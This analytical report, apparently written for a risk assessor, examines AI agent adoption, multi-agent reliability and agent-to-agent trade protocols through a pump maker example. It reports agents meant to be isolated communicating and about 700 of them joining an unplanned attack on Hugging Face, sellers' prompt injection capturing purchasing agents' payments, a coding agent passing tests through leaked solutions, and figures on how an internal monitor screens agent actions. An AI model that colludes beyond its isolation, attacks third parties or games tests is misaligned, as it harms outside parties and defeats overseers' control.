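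The figures are also much lower for particular kinds of work. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* breaks down McKinsey's results by function, with 12% of respondents reporting that they are scaling agents in IT and 3% in manufacturing. In Tinkoff and colleagues' own table, supply chain management and product development fall between 5% and 9%. These two functions are the closest to the work of the pump maker's three agents, so most of the growth has probably happened in other functions.

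The share of respondents crediting AI with profit, however, barely changed. In the McKinsey survey, 37% attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before. The question covered all kinds of AI, so we can't tell how much of that profit came from agents. Gains may have grown at firms that already had some, but the share reporting a large effect (at least 5% of profit and "significant" value) also stayed flat, at about 6%. This somewhat weakens the consultant's claim, because foundries are more likely to copy a pump maker that is visibly making money. Gartner (2026) surveyed 101 procurement chiefs in January and February and similarly found that individual productivity gains weren't yet improving results for teams or companies.

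BCG's *Scaling Agentic AI in Tech Procurement* offers an explanation for flat profits. Many of the benefits of agents appear only when a company connects several workflows and reorganises the work around them, so pilots understate what full deployment would bring. BCG quotes a car industry executive whose early pilots saved time that the company couldn't turn into money until it had redesigned the whole procurement process. This explanation is plausible, and if it is true, profits could rise quite suddenly after years of little change. But profits would also stay flat if agents didn't pay. Nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's most successful respondents had redesigned their workflows, against one-quarter of the rest, though well-run companies may be more likely both to redesign their work and to succeed. Separating the two explanations would take before-and-after figures from firms that redesigned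 their work and from similar firms that didn't.

### Firms, workers and wording

The Census figure has different problems. Until November 2025, the question covered AI used "in producing goods or services", but it now covers AI used "in any business function", according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Some of the apparent growth across the two periods therefore comes from the change in wording. Within the new series, the share rose by four percentage points between the start of 2026 and the end of July, but Tran notes that in a February survey about half of the businesses using AI didn't appear to use it for any specified task.

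Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed the Census Bureau's more detailed questions. Distribution, production and sourcing were the functions least likely to involve AI, whereas 52% of the businesses using AI used it in sales and marketing. About 117,000 businesses responded, only about 10% of those the bureau approached. A sample that large keeps chance errors small, but the results could still be biased if firms that answer surveys differ from those that don't.

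Weighting can change the result even more than wording. If one firm has 910 workers, nine others have ten each, and only the large one uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI but 91% of workers are employed by a firm that does. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the Census survey, which put AI use at 18% of firms in late 2025, with an Atlanta Fed survey that weights firms by employment and put it at 78%. Weighting explains only part of this gap, since *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the Census figure rises to just 32% when weighted the same way. The rest must come from differences in the samples and questions. Neither firms nor workers are the ideal unit for assessing a cascade, because a foundry with 60 employees may be the only source of a casting that ten pump makers need.

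John Haltiwanger, one of the researchers behind the Census paper, said of earlier measures that "the existing information is not great" (Richmond Fed, *Measuring AI Adoption*, 2026).

### Surveys from people who sell the work

The procurement surveys have more relevant questions but far fewer respondents. The 5% figure that AlixPartners published in April 2026 seems to come from its *Resilience* (2025), which polled about 120 procurement leaders in mid-2025. The figure is therefore more than a year old, and agents have improved a great deal since. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Only 5% of Procurement Organizations Have Truly Scaled GenAI* reports another 5%, from the consultancy EFESO. EFESO's figure is for widespread use of generative AI, while AlixPartners' is for full deployment of AI in general, so the two don't confirm each other.

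The Zycus survey comes closest to measuring how far agents already act, because it covers agents that negotiate purchases. Eighty-two percent of respondents were open to using such agents, and 6% already did. But an agent that negotiates may still need a buyer's signature to complete the purchase.

McKinsey, AlixPartners, BCG and EFESO all sell advice on this kind of project. High adoption figures can help them sell it, but so can low ones if they come with a warning that early movers are pulling ahead. AlixPartners accompanies its 5% figure with a warning that the time left to catch up may be running out fast. It also reports that AI added 4.7 percentage points to profit margins at firms with mature deployments and 3.6 at the others. Those numbers are estimates made by clients, prospective clients or people very like them, and firms that already had healthy margins can more easily afford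 AI. I would put more weight on the survey's counts than on its profit estimates.

### The missing figure

None of these sources gives the share of orders, bookings and design changes that one firm's agent sends and another firm's agent accepts without a person approving them at either end. That figure would matter most. It is needed to work out R between firms when estimating how failures spread, and to assess a deployment cascade, because it would show whether agents at one firm are creating work for agents at the next.

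Adoption rates aren't enough to work out the share of trading relationships in which agents act on both sides. If 7% of firms had agents and firms chose their trading partners at random, both sides would have one in about 0.5% of trading relationships (0.07²). If adoption doubled to 14%, that share would quadruple to about 2%. But large companies adopt first and may do much of their business with one another, which would raise the share. Many of the agents in that 7% also can't act without approval, which would lower it. An estimate made this way could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

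In the negotiations documented above, only one side uses software. Walmart's chatbot negotiates with a human representative of the supplier. *Negotiating with a robot*, from CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, describes the same arrangement at companies that use negotiation software, where a person has the final say on the price. Researchers have had agents bargain with each other in experiments, but that doesn't show how common it is in trade. Negotiation between agents may not stay rare. Genuine Cable Group, an American firm with tens of thousands of suppliers, was training a chatbot to negotiate with them in 2023, and MIT Sloan Management Review reports that the firm's chief executive expected many of his own customers to use chatbots to negotiate with him. A firm in that position would have agents involved in both its buying and its selling, and a fault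 could pass straight through it.

The pump maker could measure its own half of the figure now by recording, for every order, whether an agent proposed it, who approved it and how long the approval took. For the other half, it could ask suppliers to state on the order confirmation whether a person accepted the order. If suppliers answered no for 60 of the 1,200 orders that the agent sent on its own, then 3% of the month's 2,000 orders would have passed from agent to agent without anyone approving them. The company would also know which suppliers to call first if the agent had been reading the wrong drawing.

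## Testing whether many agents can do one job together

The pump maker's procurement agent already sends small orders on its own. Suppose the company now wants its design, procurement and logistics agents to take a new pump from drawing to delivery, with no person passing the work from one agent to the next. Cooperation should be easiest here because the agents have the same owner and goal, so they have no reason to mislead each other, as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent might. If agents often fail even under these conditions, the risk officer should be more worried, and foundries have less reason to copy the pump maker.

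### Reliability over many steps

Suppose a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, the steps fail independently, and a single failure spoils the job. The chance that the whole job succeeds is then pⁿ. For 50 steps at 99% each, this is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 95% each, it is about 8%. To finish nine out of ten 50-step jobs, the agents would need to get 99.8% of steps right.

Ordering the parts for one pump could easily take 50 steps, since somebody has to read each dimension, convert the units, find the supplier's part number, compare prices and fit the delivery date to the production plan. An agent that performs well in a demonstration of one step could therefore fail at most whole orders.

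Real agents can do worse than the formula predicts. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on how agents fail and describes a "no-recovery bottleneck", in which an agent accepts a wrong intermediate result deep into a long job and most systems have little ability to notice and go back. In one experiment it cites, web-browsing agents succeeded 40–50% of the time on short versions of a task, but less than 10% of the time when the same task came in the middle of a long history. The agents mostly lost track of the objective and repeated themselves.

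Agents can also do better than the formula predicts, because a mistake corrected in time doesn't spoil the job. The same review reports that METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, attributes most of the growth in that length to better reliability and recovery from errors. It therefore makes sense to measure the success of whole jobs as well as single steps. If the pump maker's agents get 99% of steps right and finish 75% of 50-step orders, they must be recovering from some of their mistakes, or making several in the same order.

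### Checking and retrying

A checker can improve these figures a great deal. Suppose an agent gets 5% of steps wrong. A checker catches 90% of the wrong results and passes all the right ones, and the agent tries again whenever the checker rejects its work. Each attempt can end in three ways:

- it is right and passes (95%)
- it is wrong and passes (0.5%)
- it is wrong and goes back for another attempt (4.5%)

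About 0.52% (0.5/95.5) of the attempts that pass are wrong. In general, an error rate e and a catch rate c leave an error rate of e(1 − c)/(1 − ec). The chance of getting all 50 steps right rises from 8% to about 77%, although neither the agent nor the checker is especially good.

This calculation assumes that the agent has a fresh chance of success at each attempt and that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. Suppose instead that 2 steps in 100 mislead both of them, for example because a drawing is in inches and both read it as millimetres. On those steps, the agent always makes the same mistake and the checker always approves it. In another 3 steps in 100, the agent makes ordinary errors, and the checker catches 90% of those as before. The agent still gets 5% of steps wrong at first, but the chance of finishing the job is now only about 31%. Even if the checker caught every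 ordinary error, the chance couldn't rise above 36% (0.98⁵⁰), however often the agent tried again.

The best checker is therefore one that works differently from the agent. Albayaydh and colleagues give the example of TravelPlanner, a test in which a model has to plan a trip of several days that satisfies many conditions at once. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 0.6% of the time, and a later model about 10%. When researchers combined such models with external critics and formal verifiers, which are programs that test a plan against explicit rules such as keeping hotel bills within the budget, the best result was about 65%. These models are old, but the comparison is still useful because a formal verifier doesn't process a plan the way a language model does.

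The evidence on how often agents and checkers share mistakes is less direct. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments with copies of the company's own models. When 30 agents on one model started building a game at once, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. More than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another. The experiments didn't measure how often a checker approved a mistake of a kind it would have made itself, but agents that choose the same name and the same project may well misread the same drawing. Using a different model as the checker should help somewhat, though it probably won't remove the problem, because in a comparison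 cited by Reid and colleagues, two wrong models often gave the same wrong answer.

The pump maker could measure shared mistakes on its own orders. The agent would carry out 1,000 real steps, and an engineer would inspect all of them and count how many of the agent's mistakes the checker had passed. At an error rate of 5%, the agent would make about 50 mistakes. This would be better than having the engineer plant errors for the checker to find, which would probably make the checker look more reliable than it is, because the engineer wouldn't know which errors the model tends to miss.

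### Four ways to arrange the agents

Suppose the company wants quotes for 40 parts and has several agents to collect them. Most published work compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Where it loses time | Where it loses information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each works alone, and a program or another agent combines the results | Several agents may do the same work | No agent learns what another has found |
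| Centralised | An orchestrator hands out the work and checks what comes back | Agents wait while the orchestrator reads | The orchestrator works from summaries, which may omit something important |
| Decentralised | The agents message one another until they settle on an answer | Every agent has to read what the others write | The group may settle before anyone mentions a fact that only one agent knows |
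| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the agents, who also message one another | Agents spend time on both kinds of message | An agent may receive one instruction from the orchestrator and a different one from a colleague |

An orchestrator can quickly become a bottleneck. If it needs two minutes to check each quote and each agent needs half an hour to obtain one, the orchestrator can keep up with 15 agents. Adding a sixteenth would only lengthen the queue. The company could add a second orchestrator, but then the two would have to coordinate.

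A decentralised group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 8 agents form 28 pairs and 32 agents form 496. Most pairs may never exchange a message, but somebody has to decide which ones should. Without that decision, agents can get in one another's way by doing the same sensible thing. When Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system of limited capacity and gave them no other means of coordinating, the agents began checking the queue up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

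Information is harder to track than time. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job or two properties. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option. Each agent also knew something the others didn't, and these private facts together favoured the right one. The agents discussed the choice and voted. Groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, over 400 trials per model. Choosing at random would have been right 50% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

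The pump maker's agents could fail in this way. All three might have records showing that an overseas foundry is cheap and has good references, while only the design agent's records show that the foundry's alloy is slightly too brittle, and only the logistics agent's show that the nearest port can't lift the casting. If those two agents each mention their concern once and then defer to the apparent agreement, the company buys from the wrong foundry. One agent with access to all three sets of records might do better, provided it can usefully read that much.

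### A controlled comparison

Early work on such systems mostly catalogued failures. In 2025, according to a summary by Albayaydh and colleagues, Cemri and colleagues examined seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and found that the gains over a single agent were often minimal. Cemri and colleagues used records of what the agents had done to identify 14 kinds of failure, in three groups. About 42% of failures came from how people had specified the system, for example by giving agents vague roles or no rule for when to stop. About 37% came from agents misunderstanding one another or failing to share what they knew, and about 21% came from poor checking or stopping at the wrong time. The list is still a useful prompt for assessors, but the percentages describe software and models from early 2025 and probably don't apply to current systems.

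A catalogue of failures can't show whether a single agent would have done better with the same resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by comparing a single agent with each of the four arrangements. Each had the same instructions, tools and total computation budget, which a group had to divide among its members. The budget averaged 4,800 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per attempt. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

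The April 2026 version of the paper covers six benchmarks. Four were run with all nine models in all five arrangements, giving 45 configurations each. The other two have 40 each because one model was no longer available, bringing the total to 260. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and then the relative change when independent or centralised agents did the work instead.

| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralised agents |
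|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative, so the 80.8% gain means that centralised agents solved 63.1% of the financial tasks instead of 34.9%. Decentralised agents did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Using a group changed performance by an average of −0.3% across all the benchmarks and arrangements, but that average would poorly predict the effect on any one of these tasks.

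Kim and colleagues attribute the two extremes to the structure of the work. In the financial tasks, one agent could read the news about a merger while another read the company's filings and a third considered the effect on its operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to go through the same material in order and tended to cover each part thinly. To craft an object in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and then crafts, and each step depends on the one before. In a group, one agent researched the recipe and another checked the inventory, although the agent doing the crafting could have seen both at once. The group used its budget on messages about a job that could hardly be divided.

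The software and command-line results deserve less weight than the others because those benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration. That typically leaves an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points either way for a single configuration. Averaging over eight models reduces this uncertainty, but a difference of 3% is still too small to mean much.

### What the 17 and the 4 mean

The most quoted result from this work is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised agents 4.4 times, figures that some later papers mistakenly credit to Cemri and colleagues. The factor is 7.8 for decentralised agents and 5.1 for hybrid ones. The 17.2 figure cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because a single agent failed at about 53% of the tasks, and 17 times that would exceed 100%.

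The 17.2 is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, which Kim and colleagues derived from the tokens in records of the agents' work. They also give a simpler measure, the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which is between about 1.1 and 1.3. Independent agents succeeded 37.0% of the time on average and a single agent 46.6%, so the ratio of their failure rates is 63.0/53.4, or 1.18. By the same calculation, centralised agents failed almost exactly as often as a single agent. A company estimating how many wrong orders to expect should use the simpler measure.

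Neither number is the spread number R, because the independent agents in this experiment never exchanged messages and so could not pass errors to one another. Their mistakes reached the final answer because the program that combined their answers did not compare them. A majority vote might have done better. If three agents are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the majority is right about 97% of the time. But agents running the same model can make the same mistakes, which a vote would not correct.

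Even the more modest conclusion, that checking by an orchestrator explains the better results, is less certain than the quotations suggest. When Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the arrangements, such as the amount of communication, error amplification no longer predicted performance on its own, but only in combination with how well a single agent did on the task.

### When a group is worth having

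The most robust predictor was the performance of a single agent. Once one agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, adding others tended to make the results worse. This rule held in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. That caution seems right, because they used only six benchmarks and their full statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance.

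Part of the pattern is also unavoidable, because if one agent succeeds 90% of the time, a group can gain at most ten percentage points but can lose up to ninety. Models have improved since this experiment, so a single agent now probably exceeds the threshold on many more tasks. If the rule still holds, a group will be worth using for fewer jobs as models improve.

A company, however, can give a group more computation than it would give one agent. Kim and colleagues held the total constant to separate the effect of the arrangement from the effect of using more computation. That suited their question, but the pump maker may be glad to pay ten times as much for computation if the quotes arrive on Monday instead of Thursday. The experiment doesn't show whether paying more would get the quotes out sooner. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised group 27.7 and a hybrid group 44.3,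 but some of these turns can run at the same time, so we can't infer how long the job took from the number of turns.

Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs, review one another's findings and submit them to a separate agent for a final decision. With the Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. Independent agents, each assigned to one part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. But about half of the group's flaws were in places where the independent agents had no instructions to look. Without those flaws, the group's figure doubles to roughly 200,000 tokens per flaw, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so a company might reasonably use both.

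Searching for flaws can be divided among many agents easily, because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil another's work. The same is true of collecting 40 quotes. Designing a pump, choosing a foundry for its casing and planning the delivery are closer to the crafting task, since each decision changes the next. A firm might do best with many agents for the quotes and one agent, or one person, for the chain of decisions that follows.

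### Adding more agents

Kim and colleagues tested groups of up to nine agents. With the weaker of two Google models, performance improved up to seven agents and then declined. With the stronger model, the gains from a centralised group began to shrink after five agents. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Their fitted curve predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, though ten is outside the range they tested.

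Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had groups of up to 32 agents write eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. They varied the number of agents but kept the roles and instructions the same. The number of tokens used per agent fell as groups grew to around eight agents, then rose.

Total token use rose all the way from one agent to 32, so a single agent used the fewest tokens for a fixed job. Average use per agent was lowest at eight, but this doesn't show that eight is the best size for a team. In this part of their work, Wu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the applications or the time taken, so we don't know what the extra agents contributed.

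They did measure quality when they tested their own centralised arrangement on five applications. It completed 84% of the required functions, against 51% for an older multi-agent framework called MetaGPT, but used four times as many tokens and took nearly six times as long. It completed slightly more functions than Claude Code, a commercial coding agent (85.7% against 82.0%). It used about the same number of tokens as Claude Code but took a third longer. With only five applications, the difference in quality could be due to chance.

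How well agents work together on shared code depends heavily on the model. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents tested lost nearly half their capability when two shared a job. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, and measured the share of proposed code changes that reached the common version. That share fell as the groups grew, and fell steeply for two older models. At 80 agents, those two models proposed 876 and 980 changes and completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted.

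Newer models completed most of their changes, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so with agents that hardly worked together and kept mostly to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got its changes accepted. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference, and the games were bad in every case.

A company that measured only the share of accepted changes would have wrongly concluded that all the newer models had learned to cooperate. The pump maker could make a similar mistake if its design and procurement agents stopped contradicting each other because neither was reading the other's files.

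### The largest groups so far

Projects in 2026 have used far more agents than any of these experiments. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes the use of about 50 workflows to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to another programming language. A workflow may involve more than one agent, so 50 isn't necessarily the number of agents. Porting suits a group unusually well because the work divides by file or function, and anyone can check the new program by giving it and the old one the same input and comparing the results.

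Anthropic has the largest published count of agents working at once. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The total would be the same if 3,000 engineers each had ten agents working on separate problems, so the figure doesn't show whether 30,000 agents could do one job together. Anthropic says that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning they do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

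The figures on supervision are more useful to an assessor. A monitor screened every action before it took place, and of more than a billion decisions in August it blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system checked records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person. Mint describes the monitoring as a way to catch threats and harmful patterns of behaviour, so clumsy or mistaken code might pass, and one in 47,000 should not be treated as the agents' error rate. The figures do show that a company can run this many agents only if software does nearly all of the checking, which makes mistakes shared by agents and monitors more important.

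The third group formed without its owner's permission. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill in computer security attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. These totals don't show how efficiently the agents divided the work, or whether 50 of them could have done the same. But the agents did communicate a great deal around a common activity that their owner hadn't planned. If a company's diagram labels its agents "independent", an assessor should therefore check which files, networks and message boards those agents can actually reach.

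### From software to purchasing and transport

Most of the successes above are in software, where an agent can often test its work within a minute, discard it if it fails and try again. An agent that needs 20 attempts to get a function right may still finish in a morning. But if the pump maker's procurement agent chooses an unsuitable foundry, the company may not find out until the casting cracks eight weeks later. At that rate, the company would learn from about six attempts a year and pay for each of them.

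Even in software, an agent can pass the tests without doing the job. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a re-examination of one coding agent's results on SWE-bench, a widely used set of software repair tasks. After researchers removed cases in which the solution had leaked or the tests were too weak, the agent's success rate fell from about 12.5% to 4%. Purchasing has fewer tests, so a company would find it harder to notice that its agents were passing for the wrong reasons.

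Some purchasing and transport work can still be tested as easily as code. A program can check the arithmetic on an order, compare a seal's diameter with the drawing, confirm that a part number exists, or reject a load that exceeds the truck's limit. Experience with software is encouraging for these steps, but much less helpful for steps that depend on what a supplier or carrier later does, such as whether a foundry will deliver on time.

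Once the other steps have been tested, the reliability of the whole job depends mostly on the steps that nobody can check in advance. Suppose 40 of the 50 steps in an order can be tested easily, which raises their success rate to 99.9% each, and the other ten each succeed 98% of the time. The chance of completing the order without errors is 0.999⁴⁰ × 0.98¹⁰, or about 79%. Making the 40 testable steps perfect would raise it only to 82%, while raising the other ten to 99% would bring it to 87%. Human buyers can't test those ten steps in advance either, so the company should compare the agents' record with its buyers' record rather than with perfection.

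The company could run a fairly cheap experiment by giving the agents last year's orders, with only the information that the buyers had at the time. It could run one agent and then a centralised group on the same orders, and compare their mistakes, cost and time. The company would know how the agents' choice turned out only when they picked the same supplier as the buyer, because nobody placed the other orders. If the agents agreed with the buyers on 450 of 500 orders, the remaining 50 would be the ones most worth showing to an experienced buyer, though the company still wouldn't know for certain who was right.

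## Testing whether agents of different companies can deal with each other

The pump maker's agents all work towards one company's goals, and that company can let them read one another's files. When its procurement agent asks a foundry's agent for a price on 40 casings, the two agents are working towards different companies' goals, and the pump maker cannot give its agent access to the foundry's files.

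Each company now has information it would rather keep private. Suppose the foundry would sell at any price above $700 a casing and the pump maker would pay up to $900. Any price in between leaves both better off, but how they divide the $200 depends partly on what each can hide. In the last section, one agent with all the facts did better than a group. Here no agent can have all the facts, because the owners' interests are opposed. The foundry also has to check whom the other agent represents and how much it can spend, since a message could come from an impostor or from a real agent that is authorized to spend only $2,000. Finally, the foundry needs an agreement that somebody can enforce, because the two companies have no shared manager to settle a dispute if the pump maker refuses to pay after the metal is poured.

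Companies have long dealt with all this through purchase orders, signatures and courts. It is less clear how much of that still works when no person reads the messages.

### One purchase of castings

The table follows the purchase from request to payment, and then to a dispute. The figures are invented.

| Stage | What happens | What the firms need |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The pump maker's agent looks for foundries that can cast the steel at the right size | A way to find suppliers' agents and learn what they can do |
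| Identity | It contacts one foundry's agent | Proof that each agent belongs to the company it names |
| Authority | It asks for 40 casings at up to $900 each | Proof that its owner allows this purchase at this price |
| Offer | The foundry's agent quotes $820 each, with delivery in nine weeks | Terms that mean the same thing to both sides |
| Contract | The pump maker's agent accepts | A record of the terms, and owners who are bound by it |
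| Payment | The pump maker pays $32,800 after delivery | A transfer that matches the order |
| Remedy | Six casings crack under test | Somebody who can decide who bears the loss and enforce the decision |

An assessor should test identity checks and authority checks separately. A foundry could correctly identify a pump maker's agent and still accept an order that the agent had no authority to place.

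### What the protocols supply

A protocol is an agreed format for messages between programs. Three of them cover much of the purchase.

Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents built by different companies find each other and hand over work. An agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents use the card to send it tasks (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). Version 1.0, released in March 2026, added cryptographic signatures to the cards. A2A therefore provides discovery and part of identity. A signature can show that a card came from the foundry, but not whether the foundry's furnaces work well.

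The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. The foundry's agent might use it to look up the furnace schedule before quoting a date, but the dealing between the two companies takes place outside MCP.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with authority and payment. IBM's *AI gets a wallet* describes how it works for a shopper. The shopper signs an "intent mandate", which can include price limits, timing and other conditions. Once the agent finds an item, a "cart mandate" fixes the exact item and price. If the shopper is present, she approves the cart herself. Otherwise the agent generates the cart mandate on her behalf when an item meets her conditions. For the castings, the intent mandate might allow 40 casings at no more than $900 each by a certain date.

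The signatures prove who authorised what, which would be useful evidence in a dispute, but not that the order is right. If the design agent recorded the wrong diameter, the mandate contains that error with a valid signature, and the foundry has less reason to query it than it would an odd email. Signed orders could therefore reduce fraud while raising q, the chance that a recipient adopts a fault.

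A common format also does not ensure that agents interpret a message the same way. The two agents in Reid and colleagues' coffee example could exchange well-formed messages and still disagree about whether 18 meant bags or crates.

Some of this work is unfinished. When Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in 2025, it listed agent identity, delegated authority and reputation among the topics for further standards. In April 2026 it gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) lists the alliance's aims as verifiable instructions from users, proof that an agent acts for a particular user within set limits, and trusted delegation for purchases. The alliance said it would review AP2 and develop it further. The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*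 reports that support for payments with no human present, the part that matters most for autonomous purchasing, was added in the version Google released at the time of the donation, making it among the newest parts of AP2.

The protocols leave the last stage, and much of the contract stage, to law, including whether the pump maker is bound when its agent exceeds its authority and who pays for the cracked casings. Two companies that already trade with each other can settle much of this in advance with an ordinary contract in which each agrees to honour its agent's orders up to a limit. Strangers can't do this as easily, so dealings between agents will probably spread first among firms that know each other. That would make an open market of agents a poor model of the early stages of a cascade.

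### How widely firms use them

The bodies that maintain these protocols publish adoption figures, but the figures measure quite different things.

| Protocol | Figure | Date | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | More than 150 organisations support it | April and August 2026 | How many use it, and for what |
| MCP | 97 million downloads a month of its developer kits, and 10,000 active servers | December 2025 | How many downloads led to use |
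| MCP | Tool calls from ChatGPT users at 98 times their January level | August 2026 | The number of calls |
| AP2 | More than 60 companies collaborating with Google | At its launch in 2025 | The number of payments |

The A2A figure comes from the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) and was still "over 150" when the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August. The foundation says A2A is in production use in supply chains, but its detailed examples are a Huawei phone assistant that passes tasks to apps, and WeChat, which lets such assistants start messages and calls.

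The MCP download figure comes from Soria Parra's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), and the growth figure from the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). The growth is striking, but one request to prepare for a meeting can produce several calls, to a calendar, an inbox and a document store. None of these figures measures how many purchases one company's agent made from another company's agent, which the adoption surveys also left out.

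The standards also compete. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants against waiting for one winner, because there probably won't be one. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the three companies were still working to make their protocols compatible. A foundry with ten customers might have to support several formats, or wait until its largest customer chooses for it.

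### A simulated market

Agents may buy badly even when every message arrives and every signature is valid. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to study this problem. In the larger version, 100 agents bought for customers and 300 sold for fictional businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each buying agent could search, ask questions, receive proposals and pay.

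Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features such as parking. A purchase that met all of these requirements was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. For a meal that costs $20 on average, a customer who pays $18 gains $22 if the restaurant meets the requirements and loses $18 if it doesn't. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses.

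When the researchers handed each agent the three best-matching businesses, the best models came close to the highest possible welfare. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. Between 3 and 100 results, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. (GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and the figures in the text of Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a summary of the same work, imply a fall of only 30% for it.)

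Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. That doesn't fully explain why performance fell with more search results, because Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted over a hundred and still did worse. Bansal and colleagues suggest that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill up the agent's context window and produce poor early proposals, which the agent then accepts.

The agents strongly favoured early proposals. Across the models, they chose the first proposal 60–100% of the time and the third almost never, which the paper summarises as an advantage of 10 to 30 times for the fastest business. The smallest advantage was 4.5 times, for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors. The published percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 trials for each. A split of 93.3% to 6.7% would then be 14 choices against one, and a single different choice would have halved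 the ratio. With so few trials, the preference is clear but its size is uncertain. The researchers also used three identical businesses to test whether the order of search results mattered. If they did the same for proposals, choosing the first one did not leave the customer worse off.

In the pump industry, this habit would favour a foundry that quotes in two minutes over one whose engineer studies the drawing for a day. The pump maker could prevent much of this by keeping all quotes sealed until Friday, then giving them to its agent together in random order. The experiment had no such rule. Its 10-to-30 figure comes from agents that could buy at once, so it is weak evidence about purchases with a deadline.

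Sellers can also try to mislead the buying agent. Some businesses in the simulation claimed false awards, and others used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the agent in their descriptions. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the injections often drew all the payments to the cheating business, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was hardly affected. Newer models may well do better, but cheating businesses can also adapt. Neither side learned in this simulation, because each customer bought only once and businesses had no reputation to lose.

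### A market with real goods

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded employees' real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got an agent with a $100 budget, and the agents posted offers and haggled on the company's Slack without consulting anybody. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

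Anthropic ran the market four times but carried out the deals from only one run. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two runs, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. Most of the evidence on unequal models therefore comes from deals that were not carried out.

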